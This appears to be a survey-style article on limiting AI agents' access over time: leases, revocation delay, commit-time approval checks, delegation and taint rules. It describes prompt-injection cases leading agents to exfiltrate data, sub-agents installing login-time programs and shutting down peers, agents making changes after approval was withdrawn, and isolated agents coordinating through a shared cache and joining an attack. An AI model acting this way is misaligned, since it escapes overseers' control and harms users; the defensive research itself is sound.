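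The agent first tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO blocks the attempt. The agent then requests the conversion file. Before giving access, PORTICO checks whether the contract provides for a grant for this file in the current phase. It does, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing the file and adds them to the agent's options for its next turn.

A handle is a reference that only PORTICO can interpret. PORTICO records the task, file, operation and grant that each handle belongs to. The agent can't construct a handle from a file name, and a handle for reading doesn't permit writing. Handles therefore serve the same purpose as the unforgeable tickets that Hardy proposed, but PORTICO can also cancel them.

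The agent reads and edits the file through its handles, and then the tests pass. PORTICO started the test program itself, so it gets the result directly. It then ends the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options before processing the agent's next request. The old handle may still be in the agent's context, along with the file's name and contents, because ending a lease doesn't erase what the agent has read. If the agent tries the handle again, PORTICO refuses the call before it has any effect, because the grant has ended. The grant is certain to end before the next request only because PORTICO processes one request at a time; where several calls run at once, revocation may take effect late.

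### Why the agent's word does not count

When an agent announces that it has finished part of a task, PORTICO records the announcement as untrusted text, which neither closes nor extends a grant. Only a test that PORTICO ran, a phase change by the workflow software, or a decision by a logged-in person can close a grant. Reopening a closed grant also takes a new event of this kind.

The announcement comes from the agent, the one component that may have obeyed an injected instruction. If the announcement could extend a lease, an attacker would only need to make the agent write that it required more time. Letting the agent close leases also carries risk, although closing a lease only removes access. A planted instruction could make the agent close leases early and stop legitimate work. And if nothing else closed them, a deceived agent could keep its access by never reporting that it had finished,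 so the issuer would again depend on the holder's cooperation, as with a lock.

The same reasoning applies to messages from other agents. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design agent that hands a new part to a simulation agent. The design agent's report that it has finished can't replace the simulation agent's own checks, and the design agent's lease to change the drawing doesn't give the simulation agent permission to run anything. Wang and colleagues present this as an extension of their design, not an experimental result.

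PORTICO's agent still has some influence over its leases. In the timeout contract, the agent's own request triggers the grant, so a deceived agent can obtain the conversion file in any phase where the contract allows it, whether or not the work requires it. The agent can also delay the end of the grant. Because it writes the code that must work for the tests to pass, it could keep the grant open until the phase ends by leaving the file broken. An event is a good indication that a step has finished, but it doesn't guarantee that the step will finish. Adding a time limit would cap the delay.

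### What PORTICO's tests found

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never ended it. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model for programming.

| Test after the grant should have ended | PORTICO | Grants never end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a temporary file again | 0 of 10 allowed | 10 of 10 allowed |
| Script writes to a file with the old handle | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |
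| Model follows a planted instruction to reuse its handle | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |

In the ten reading tests, the two versions completed the same tasks and made the same decisions until the grant ended. In the last test, a script set up the grant, and the model used it once for legitimate work. The model then received a planted instruction to use it again to write to a file, change the project's version history or contact an outside server. The scripted writes and the model tests covered six cases each.

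This clean split is expected from the design, since a system that never withdraws access will allow its reuse and one that checks every handle will refuse it. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the scripted test a check that the software follows its protocol, and does not treat the model tests as estimates of how often attacks succeed. The results show that PORTICO's mechanism works, but not how many real attacks would arrive after a lease had ended instead of during it.

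Another comparison tested whether hiding unavailable actions from the agent helps. A third version enforced the same leases but showed the agent a wider range of actions. In 20 runs covering four tasks, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the third version blocked 84, and neither carried any out. In eight other tasks, PORTICO blocked more proposals than the third version, 48 compared with 39. Hiding options may reduce forbidden attempts in some tasks, but the protection comes from refusing the call when the agent makes it.

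PORTICO also recorded no violations in broader tests, which included 14 tasks on real software projects. Those results need more caution because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scoring program should count as a violation. They show only that PORTICO enforced its contracts, which could themselves be wrong. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the packaging notes to a contract as permitted, PORTICO granted access to them. The tests of expired access are more independent because they were scored using separate files that PORTICO never read.

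In a small trial, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted three tasks, and none violated its contract either with PORTICO or with grants that never ended. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether leases help with stronger models. Ending access can prevent an agent from finishing its task. In further runs on real projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and all 42 with grants that never ended. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave no way to renew it, and sometimes the agent did not ask for access again.

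### Measuring access that is no longer needed

PORTICO's tests record whether an expired permission still works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure how much unnecessary access an agent has along the way, including access that nobody ever misuses. At step *t*, let *Aₜ* be the set of permissions the agent can use and *Nₜ* the set it needs for that step. Their main measure, which they call Capability-Step Exposure, adds up the unnecessary permissions over all *T* steps:

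exposure = |*A*₁ \ *N*₁| + |*A*₂ \ *N*₂| + … + |*A_T* \ *N_T*|

Here |*Aₜ* \ *Nₜ*| is the number of permissions in *Aₜ* that are not in *Nₜ*. Each unnecessary permission adds 1 for every step it stays available.

An agent may hold permissions that it doesn't need at a given step. Stale exposure counts those it needed earlier and won't need again. Never-required exposure counts those that no step of the task needs. The rest are early, because a later step will need them. Residual privilege debt is a separate measure of how many permissions are still available after the task has ended.

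In a three-step task, an agent reads a stored object, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. The first policy grants all three permissions at the start and never removes them. The on-demand policy grants each permission when the agent first needs it, but also never removes it. The step lease grants each permission only for the step that needs it.

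| Step | All at the start | On demand, then kept | Step lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 unnecessary | 0 | 0 |
| Configure | 2 unnecessary | 1 unnecessary | 0 |
| Send | 2 unnecessary | 2 unnecessary | 0 |
| Total exposure | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Of the six units under the first policy, three are early and three are stale. All three units under the on-demand policy are stale. Granting access later therefore removes the early exposure but leaves the stale exposure unchanged. Both policies also leave the agent with three permissions after it finishes its work.

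The distinction matters for injected instructions because an agent typically encounters them partway through a task. If the agent still has read permission when it reads a hostile reply at the last step, the attacker can exploit that permission whether it was granted at the start of the task or when the agent first needed it.

Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations, with a further policy that gave the agent every permission in the relevant area. The averages were as follows:

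| Policy | Total exposure | Stale exposure | Never-required exposure | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| All task permissions at the start | 26 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| On demand, then kept | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing permissions carefully cuts total exposure from 117.33 to 26, by far the largest reduction. But stale exposure is 13 under every policy except the step lease, so access still needs to end with the step that needed it, even when permissions are chosen well or granted late.

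These averages follow from how Yu and colleagues built the workflows, as no model took part in this test. Each step needed one new permission, which no later step needed. Stale exposure in a task of *T* steps is therefore 0 + 1 + … + (*T* − 1), or *T*(*T* − 1)/2. The workflows had four, five, six or seven steps, which give 6, 10, 15 and 21, an average of 13. The step lease has zero stale exposure by definition.

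The formula is still useful for longer tasks, because stale exposure grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A task with 50 steps would accumulate 1,225 units. The true figure would be lower because real agents use many permissions repeatedly, but permissions that do little harm in a short task can accumulate considerably in an agent that works all day.

### A live test and its limits

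Yu and colleagues also let a model choose its own actions in one simulated email task. Qwen2 7B, a small model well behind current ones, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the approved reply, it received a planted delivery receipt with an instruction to send a second email to an outside address. The model tried to send that email in all 12 runs that included the receipt. The email went out in all nine runs where permissions persisted and in none of the three with a step lease. In those three, the model received a refusal, then completed its task by archiving the original message.

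This is a small test. The three runs under each policy produced identical sequences of actions, so they amount to one observation per policy. But the test does show when a lease is most useful. The model was deceived every time, and the outcome depended entirely on whether it still had permission to send.

The timing of the attack also favored the lease, because the agent had just finished sending. If the planted text had been in the original message, the agent would have read it two steps before it received permission to send, and could have acted on it then. The prototype generally checks which tool an agent uses but not the arguments, so the step lease alone would not have stopped an email to the wrong person. Leases limit when an agent can act, but narrow grants are still needed to limit what it can do in that time.

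At every step, the step lease received the correct permission from a list the researchers had written in advance, which is another advantage no deployed system has. Yu and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper limit on what leases can achieve. PORTICO works without such a list, but someone has to write its contracts, and its unfinished tasks suggest what happens when a contract doesn't match the work. A policy that predicted each step's needs would sometimes refuse a necessary permission or leave an unnecessary one open. Neither study measures how often a realistic policy would make these errors.

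Both studies also test a single agent that plans and acts, and Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude handovers between agents. Neither study therefore covers the handovers in the three-agent company where leases protect least. The Publisher would be better protected, since it would hold no lease on the customer list while it worked through the task file, unless the file itself could trigger one. But the Reader needs its lease on the shared folder just after it has read the planted page. When that lease ends a minute later, the note with the attacker's request stays in the folder, and the Planner opens it under its own valid lease.

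## After access is withdrawn: delay, delegation and actions already under way

Suppose a staff member spots a strange entry in the task file and revokes the Publisher's permission to send email. If every call goes through one monitor with its own records, as in PORTICO, the next email fails. Larger systems often spread this work over several services, and the Publisher can keep sending email until the revocation reaches whichever service accepts its calls.

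### Why a revoked credential keeps working

An agent often proves its permissions with a signed token, like those AgentCap issues. A mail server can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued the token, so checks are fast and still work when that service is offline. But the token records an earlier decision and doesn't change when the issuer withdraws the permission. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives 15 to 60 minutes as the usual lifetime of access tokens under OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to an account.

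Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this with the problem of cache coherence in processor design. Each core keeps local copies of data from shared memory, and when one core changes the data, the other cores' copies are out of date. In Parakhin's model, a revocation is the change, and every token still in circulation is an outdated copy. A standard hardware scheme labels each core's copy as modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. For an agent, the corresponding states are being able to pass a permission on, holding it alone, holding it with other agents, and having lost it.

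The model also includes the interval after the issuer sends a revocation and before anyone confirms it. An agent can still act during that time, so an analysis that treats revocation as instantaneous undercounts unauthorised actions.

### How many actions get through

Suppose an agent performs *v* actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time. If no service checks a timed lease against the issuer's records, an agent whose access is revoked just after the lease begins keeps that access for the whole lifetime *L* and performs up to *v* × *L* unauthorised actions. If the issuer sends out a revocation immediately, the agent loses access when the message arrives, after a network delay *d*, so the bound is *v* × *d*. If the agent's side checks the current status every *c* ticks, the bound is *v* × (*c* + *d*).

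A credential can expire after *n* uses instead of after a set time. If the agent has used it *k* times when the issuer revokes the permission, *n* − *k* uses remain. After those, the agent has to request a new credential, which the issuer refuses. The agent can therefore perform at most *n* unauthorised actions, however fast it works, provided that something outside the agent keeps the count.

Parakhin works through the case of an agent that performs 100 actions per tick:

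| Method | Setting | Bound | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed lease | 60-tick lifetime | *v* × *L* | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 ticks, 1-tick delay | *v* × (*c* + *d*) | 2,400 |
| Immediate revocation | 5-tick delay | *v* × *d* | 500 |
| Use limit | 50 uses | *n* | 50 |

The row for periodic checks is based on a shorter network delay than the row for immediate revocation. With the same five-tick delay, the periodic-check figure would be 2,800.

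Access lifetimes that are acceptable for people can be too long for software. In one minute, a person making one request per second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 per second can make 6,000. A limit on the number of uses avoids this problem but requires more frequent renewals. With a limit of 50, one action in 50 needs a new check, and with a limit of ten, one in ten does.

Parakhin's simulation produced exactly the four numbers in the table in all ten runs. This confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence, because the simulated agent acted 100 times in every tick, the revocation came at tick 0, and the program counted actions until access ended. The largest advantage reported for use limits, a 184-fold reduction, comes from a 300-tick scenario in which the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and so could not expire before the scenario ended.

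Use limits also lose their advantage when agents are slow. In another simulation, ten agents worked in a bank with three levels of delegation, and each acted in about half of all ticks. The average number of unauthorised actions was 14.9 with immediate revocation, 29.9 with a timed lease and 32.3 with a limit of 60 uses. The lease did fairly well because only 20 of its 120 ticks remained when the revocation came, whereas an agent this slow needs about 120 ticks to reach 60 uses.

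The limit applies to each credential separately, so 20 agents with 50 uses each could perform 1,000 unauthorised actions between them. Parakhin also concedes that an attacker could devote the remaining uses to the most harmful operations available. The Publisher could give away the customer list in a single email that nobody can recall.

### Checking at the moment of the change

If one action can do all the damage, the permission check has to be part of that action. Software that checks first and acts later leaves a gap in which permission can end. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release with the owner's approval. The owner then revokes the approval, but the service confirms that the release files haven't changed and publishes them anyway.

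Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation. To commit a change is to make it permanent, and at that moment one complete, current justification must cover the exact change. The justification has up to five parts, which for the Publisher's weekly report might be:

| Part | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force | The manager hasn't withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts behind it still hold | The report is the version the manager read |
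| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | Someone has checked the figures |
| Binding | The call matches the approved change | Same recipient, attachment and text |
| Eligibility | This line of work is still active | Nobody has cancelled the mailing |

All the parts have to belong to the same justification. Suppose someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second approval covers the change at version 8, but its owner revokes it. A check that looked separately for a live approval and a current version number would find the first in the version 7 approval and the second in the revoked one, even though no live approval covers the change at version 8. Each part therefore has to carry the identifier of the justification it belongs to.

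COMMITGATE, the monitor that applies this rule, collects signed statements from the services responsible for each fact and selects a justification in which every part holds. This first check is provisional. If one service controls both the approval and the data, it checks again while holding a lock on the data, so nothing can change between the check and the write. If separate services control them, the approval service issues a reservation for exactly this change, with an expiry time and a single-use number. The data service uses up the reservation in the same indivisible step as the write.

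The data service accepts a reservation until it expires, even if the approval behind it has been withdrawn. A reservation is therefore still a lease, but it covers a single known change and can be very short. In tests with 16 workers and the two services on separate cloud machines, 96.75% of changes to different records finished within a 100-millisecond reservation. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one change in each group succeeded, because it made the version named in the other reservations out of date. COMMITGATE added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

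Commit-time authorisation can only enforce the approval it receives. If the Planner's task file makes the theft look routine and a manager approves that exact email, the justification is complete and the customer list goes out.

### Approvals in products and in tests

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, one product ran a script that had changed since a person approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. One approval screen left out a command's arguments, and in another advisory, an approval for one folder also worked in a different folder.

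Faster revocation would not have prevented any of those 12, so matching an approval to the exact action may matter more than revoking it quickly. But 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the proportions may differ in other products.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents behave when an approval disappears during their work. Five models each attempted 18 tasks in which they read records, prepared a change and then made it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service had no commit-time check:

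| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. No attacker took part, so the agents made these mistakes while trying to follow the rule.

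Some mistakes in the first column were unavoidable, since an agent without a signal often could not discover the change. The agent could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with its ordinary tools, yet GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, and Sonnet completed 9. The status tool mainly helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. No other model did so in more than half of its runs. With a commit-time check, no unauthorised change went through, but this was guaranteed because the same rule decided what to block and what to count as a violation.

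Even a notice sent promptly can arrive too late for the model to act on it. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a call until a person approves it, but then makes the call without checking the data again. The model doesn't get a turn between the approval and the call, so it can't react to anything that happens during the pause. In 23 runs where the data changed during the pause, LangChain made all 28 requested changes without valid authority. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, it made none of them.

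An agent that is refused one action may still be able to continue the task with another that it is allowed to take. In a test on coding agents, GPT, Fable and Sonnet were not told that their approval to publish to a live system had been withdrawn. When the service checked only whether the files had changed, all 12 runs published anyway. When it also checked the approval, none published to the live system. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent followed its instructions and instead published to a test system for which it had separate approval.

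### Actions already under way

Actions an agent has started may continue after staff revoke its access. The Publisher, for example, may by then have scheduled an email for the evening or placed a request in another company's queue.

Stop commands in agent frameworks often fail to stop actions already under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports tests on six frameworks. In LlamaIndex Workflows, an action running on a separate thread took effect after the cancellation. LangGraph.js confirmed a cancellation, but the cancelled action took effect afterwards. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the overdue work had finished.

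In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) set a stricter goal, that no service should accept any further action that depends on a revoked authorisation. The system first closes the authorisation in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service where an action could take effect then sets up a fence that refuses anything relying on the closed authorisation. The system must also account for messages in transit, because a message can be on its way between two services whose queues are both empty.

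If a service can't prove that its fence is in place, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting does not make it a confirmed stop. Actions that a service accepted before its fence went up remain in effect.

Zhu and Wang tested this with an action that a worker had already scheduled. Cancelling the work did not stop the action in either of two runs, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. Closing the authorisation without a fence also failed to stop it, in a single run. With a fence, the service refused the action in both runs, and also in separate tests with a restart and with a process that held outdated information. These were local tests of the software's logic, without outside providers. A real mail or cloud service might offer no way to install a fence, which would leave the result indeterminate.

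### Passing access to another agent

An agent can also keep its influence through access it has given to others. If the Planner starts a helper and lends it some of its access, the helper's lease must not allow more than the Planner's or end later. Otherwise, a deceived Planner could escape its limits by creating a helper with more access, or keep acting through the helper after its own lease had ended.

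AgentCap applies this rule to its signed tokens. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao define it, a child's token must cover the same action and resource as its parent's, allow no more calls and expire no later. It must also permit fewer further handovers, which limits the length of every chain.

Checking each child agent's limit against its parent's does not stop several children from exceeding that limit together. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an agent that may spend 100 units creates two children, each with a limit of 100, so together they can spend 200. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the children's combined budgets stay within what the parent has left.

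Successors can also combine permissions that are harmless separately, as the Reader and the Publisher do. Zhu and Wang address this by dividing an agent's authority among its successors instead of copying it, and by checking each complete action against a single authorisation. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases.

The permanent records in CapLease, which count how often an approved action has happened, also work when actions are delegated. Xu and colleagues tested 282 actions with two levels of delegation, and again with a revocation that arrived while the system was preparing the action. They found no violations in either test.

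### Revoking access down the chain

When staff revoke an agent's access, they also need to revoke the access of every agent that received it through that agent. The most direct method is to keep a record of parent and child agents. In *xChk* (2026), a system in production, deleting an agent also revokes its descendants and their keys. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover and checks every tool call. Revoking one token also invalidates those further down the chain.

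Systems without a central broker have to notify each service that accepts calls when access is withdrawn. A service could check that the whole delegation chain is still valid before every action, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the delay from these checks grows with the depth of the delegation tree.

Deochake avoids such queries by making access depend on a regular signal from the parent, called a heartbeat. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message, and its children must include a recent one whenever they prove their identity to a service. The service checks the signature with a stored key and the message's age with its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. When staff shut the parent down, the messages stop. Its descendants then lose access within a time of at most

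*W* + *h* + *ε*

where *W* is the maximum age a service accepts, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* allows for clock errors. With the recommended ten-second interval, the maximum is 40 seconds, compared with an hour for a one-hour OAuth token.

In Deochake's tests, a shutdown cut off 49 agents on four levels within the predicted time. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini made no tool calls after revocation, even when an injected instruction had got past their other safeguards. The model's age matters little because the service rejects the call whatever the model does.

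Heartbeats still leave the agent time to act. At 100 actions per second, it could perform 4,000 in 40 seconds. Heartbeats also show only that the parent is running, not that it is behaving properly. A Planner that has obeyed an injected instruction keeps sending them until someone notices and shuts it down. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can send them too, and stopping this requires telling every service to reject that key. A network failure can also block heartbeats from a healthy parent and cut off children that are behaving properly.

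Revoking every descendant can also remove too much. Suppose that the Planner and a sales assistant both delegate work to the Publisher, and staff withdraw only the Planner's delegation. The Publisher still has valid authority from the sales assistant. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the one that staff withdraw, the agents that should lose access are

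reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted source. The rule removes any agent that cannot do so without *e*.

Liu and colleagues applied the rule to records of 25 agent workflows, running each 20 times. In all 320 cases where an agent had a second source of authority, VERA preserved the agent's access, but revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation removed it. Systems can also revoke too little if each organisation deals only with its own agents. This approach missed agents in other organisations in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary.

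A system needs to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If staff withdraw both of the Publisher's delegations and the system checks them one at a time, it counts the other delegation as a remaining source of access each time and revokes nothing. VERA determines who should lose access, but not how quickly notice of the revocation reaches them.

VERA's precision may be undesirable after an injection. The Publisher still has valid authority from the sales assistant, but it has also read the Planner's task file. If that file contains an injected instruction, the Publisher can use its remaining access to carry it out.

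### Sub-agents that inherit memory

Some frameworks copy an agent's memory into the agents it creates. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined OpenClaw and compared it with two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent with its own ongoing conversation starts with its parent's full context, including the chat history, even if its task needs none of it. The sub-agent also receives most of the available tools, including the ability to run commands.

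An injected instruction in the parent's context therefore reaches every such sub-agent, even if the parent doesn't obey it or repeat it in a message. Each sub-agent can still refuse to follow the instruction, but there is one less barrier between agents.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless rule. They told a main agent to read out a particular file whenever a message contained a keyword, then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody had mentioned the file to the sub-agent, but it read the file out when it received the keyword.

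In other tests, one sub-agent used the extra access to run a program unrelated to its task and set it to start whenever the user logged in. Another shut down a fellow sub-agent, which only their parent should have been able to do. The tests also succeeded with models from five other developers, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek V3.2, which suggests that the weaknesses lie mainly in the OpenClaw framework. Cai and colleagues don't report success rates, so the results don't show how often an attack would work.

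A sub-agent inherits a snapshot of its parent's memory when it starts, so later deleting an injected instruction from the parent leaves the sub-agent's copy in place. Cai and colleagues derive this from how the framework works. Their experiment on outdated memory tested a related problem, in which a main agent recorded a file as safe while a sub-agent changed it.

Sub-agents in Hermes and Agent Zero inherit less because each one starts with instructions for its role and receives only what its parent includes. But no access rule enforces this convention, and neither framework strictly limits a sub-agent's tools to those its role requires.

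Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each child agent's tools when it starts and prevents a parent agent from granting access it doesn't have. The child would receive only the parts of its parent's memory that its role requires. If the parent later withdrew access to any of those parts, it would record the withdrawal in a shared log, which the child would check before acting. They explain how these defences would have stopped each of their tests but don't report running the tests with the defences in place.

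The log would make inherited text revocable, much like a credential. But if the sub-agent has to check the log itself, an injected instruction could lead it to skip that step. Cai and colleagues suggest that the framework could instead check the log before accepting a write and reject any action based on outdated information. Even then, a sub-agent may have copied the instruction into a shared file before the withdrawal, and memory stores can keep returning withdrawn information to agents that were never part of the chain.

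## Shared memory and workspaces: limiting what an agent may read and then do

Revoking an agent's access to a tool stops it from using the tool, but revoking its access to a file, as PORTICO does, doesn't remove what it has already read from its context. The Reader, for example, could lose its web access and still act on the planted page. Leases on reading therefore need to be combined with a check before text reaches a model, or with limits on what the agent can do afterwards.

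### Exposed reads, taint and contamination

Access control has traditionally treated reading as a threat to secrecy and writing as a threat to integrity. For example, anyone who can read a payroll file can learn the salaries, but changing them requires write access. Zha and Wang point out that reading also threatens integrity when the reader is an agent, because the text can change what the agent decides to do next.

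They call a read exposed if it puts a file's content, or a free-text version such as a summary, where it can influence decisions. That might be the model's context, its memory, a configuration loader or a channel to another agent. In an opaque read, an ordinary program opens the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or the word "valid". A program that checks the format of the Planner's task file makes an opaque read. A planted instruction in that file can't reach a model through the word "valid".

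Taint is a label for content that is untrusted or derived from untrusted content. Under Zha and Wang's rules, a file is tainted if its current version came from an attacker or another outside source, or if an agent wrote it after reading untrusted content. Once an agent makes an exposed read of anything untrusted, its state is contaminated and everything it writes afterwards is tainted. The rules treat the text as having affected the agent, because no program can determine in general whether it did.

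Security tools can track taint more finely in ordinary programs, where they follow a value from one variable to the next and detect which branch of the code it triggers. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over to language models because a model may rewrite untrusted text, let it influence the choice of a tool without copying any of it, or save it and reuse it in a later session. Labelling everything an agent writes after it reads untrusted text covers all these cases, but it also labels a lot of harmless work.

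### How RTW-A breaks the chain

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, is designed to interrupt a sequence of three events:

tainted write to a file → exposed read of that file → high-risk action

An action is high-risk if it can make the influence of untrusted content last, spread or take effect. This includes writing to trusted memory, configuration or shared state, messaging other agents or outsiders, running commands, using the network or email, and changing permissions. Reading the untrusted content and taking the high-risk action can happen weeks apart and involve different agents. In the three-agent company, the Reader writes a note, and the Planner reads it and then writes the task file. The sequence repeats when the Publisher reads the task file and sends an email.

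Preventing any of the three events breaks the chain. RTW-A intervenes at a different point for each kind of content, to disrupt legitimate work as little as possible:

| Content | Point of intervention | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | Writing | No agent can change it |
| Temporary notes for a task | Writing | A lease limits when an agent can write |
| Ordinary working files | Exposed read | An agent with high-risk actions can't read a tainted file |
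| Long-term memory | Promotion to trusted memory | Only entries that pass a fixed check load automatically |
| Web pages, emails and messages | High-risk action | The agent can read them but then loses its high-risk actions |

Fixed configuration covers the files that define an agent's role and policies. RTW-A seals these files so that only an administrator can change them, using a signed update outside the agent's normal operation. If the Publisher's instructions allow it to email only the sales director, an injected instruction can't make an agent delete that line. But sealing the line doesn't make the model follow it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

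Sealing also can't protect files that have to change during normal work. Zha and Wang found 31 files across three frameworks that could carry an injected instruction back into an agent's context. Only five entered the agent's standing instructions. The other 26, including scheduled task lists, entered as part of the current request, where models followed planted instructions more often.

Agents write temporary notes under a lease, which gives them write access for a set interval. Any planted text remains after the lease expires, as the Reader's note did in the shared folder. Zha and Wang therefore also require these notes to have low authority and a short life, and to contain no future tool calls, permission changes or lasting policies. The Reader's count of pages covered would qualify, but the Planner's task file would not, because its purpose is to tell the Publisher what to do next.

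For ordinary working files, RTW-A requires every exposed read (R) to come before the first tainted write (W), so a file's history looks like R R R W W. Opaque reads are allowed at any time, so a program can still check or compile a tainted file.

Long-term memory is divided into two stores. Agents, automatic summaries and tools can write only to a candidate store, which no agent loads automatically. Software outside the model promotes an entry to trusted memory if, and only if, it meets all of these conditions:

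- It fits a fixed schema, meaning a set of fields with specified types.
- It comes from an allowed source and applies within an allowed scope.
- Its authority is no higher than a set maximum.
- It expires within a set time.

Suppose the Reader proposes saving a competitor's name, a price and a date to memory. The entry can pass if web pages are an allowed source, because it fits a schema for prices. An entry with an instruction for every agent to send customer lists to a new address fails, because the schema has no field for instructions. When an agent later loads trusted memory, it receives only the approved fields, not the original text. The check doesn't verify that the content is true, so a false price in the correct format would also pass.

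None of these rules helps when an agent opens a hostile web page for the first time, because nobody inside the system has written to that page. RTW-A allows the read and then applies capability attenuation, which removes the agent's high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The agent can still summarise, classify and extract information. It regains full use of those actions after a context reset, or after something outside the model clears the taint.

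### The three agents under these rules

In the example company, RTW-A stops the theft but also much of the work. The first web page the Reader fetches contaminates it. Because using the network is a high-risk action, the Reader then needs approval or a fresh context before it can fetch a second page.

The Reader's notes also cause a difficulty because they are both ordinary output and shared state. Zha and Wang let a contaminated agent write ordinary output files, which then carry a taint label, but they class writing to shared state as high-risk. If the company treats the notes as ordinary output, the Planner must give up its own high-risk actions before reading them, and it then can't write the task file. This keeps the attacker's request from reaching the Publisher, but it also blocks every legitimate request based on the web.

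The company could restore some of this work by having a program extract fixed fields from the Reader's notes, such as competitor, product and price. The Planner could then write its tasks from those fields without reading the notes. It would not see anything that didn't fit a field, which may be the most useful part for market research.

### What the theorem assumes

Zha and Wang prove that, under RTW-A, attacker-controlled content cannot complete the three-event chain through any sequence of agents or files. The proof has two cases. If the content is already in a tainted file, RTW-A blocks the exposed read. If it arrives from outside the system, the agent that reads it becomes contaminated, and RTW-A blocks that agent's high-risk actions. Anything the contaminated agent writes is tainted, so a later attempt to read it falls under the first case.

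The proof assumes a slightly stricter rule than the one the software applies. In the proof, RTW-A refuses every exposed read of a tainted file, while the software refuses the read only if the agent still has high-risk actions. The conclusion still holds, because an agent without those actions can't complete the chain.

Four premises support the proof:

- Every exposed read and every high-risk action passes through the monitor.
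- Taint labels last across sessions and stay with the content.
- The system can distinguish a verified clean starting state from outside content.
- Only something outside the model can clear a taint.

#### A shared store nobody declared

A monitor can cover only the channels its designers know about. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another noticed each other's activity in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of the cache into a message board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board within a week, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

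Abrahamsson and colleagues studied how readily agents use such a channel. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for saved values, which each agent's instructions described as part of its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. The agents weren't told that others existed. With GPT-6 Astra, both of these two agents submitted the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in another researcher's independent implementation. They never did so when each agent had a private store and the same instructions.

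Whether agents read each other's entries depended heavily on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting an answer. In both implementations, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs with the instruction and in only 1 of 50 without it. Some other models rarely saved anything for their partners to find. But in the main tests, an agent read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 runs where a listing included one.

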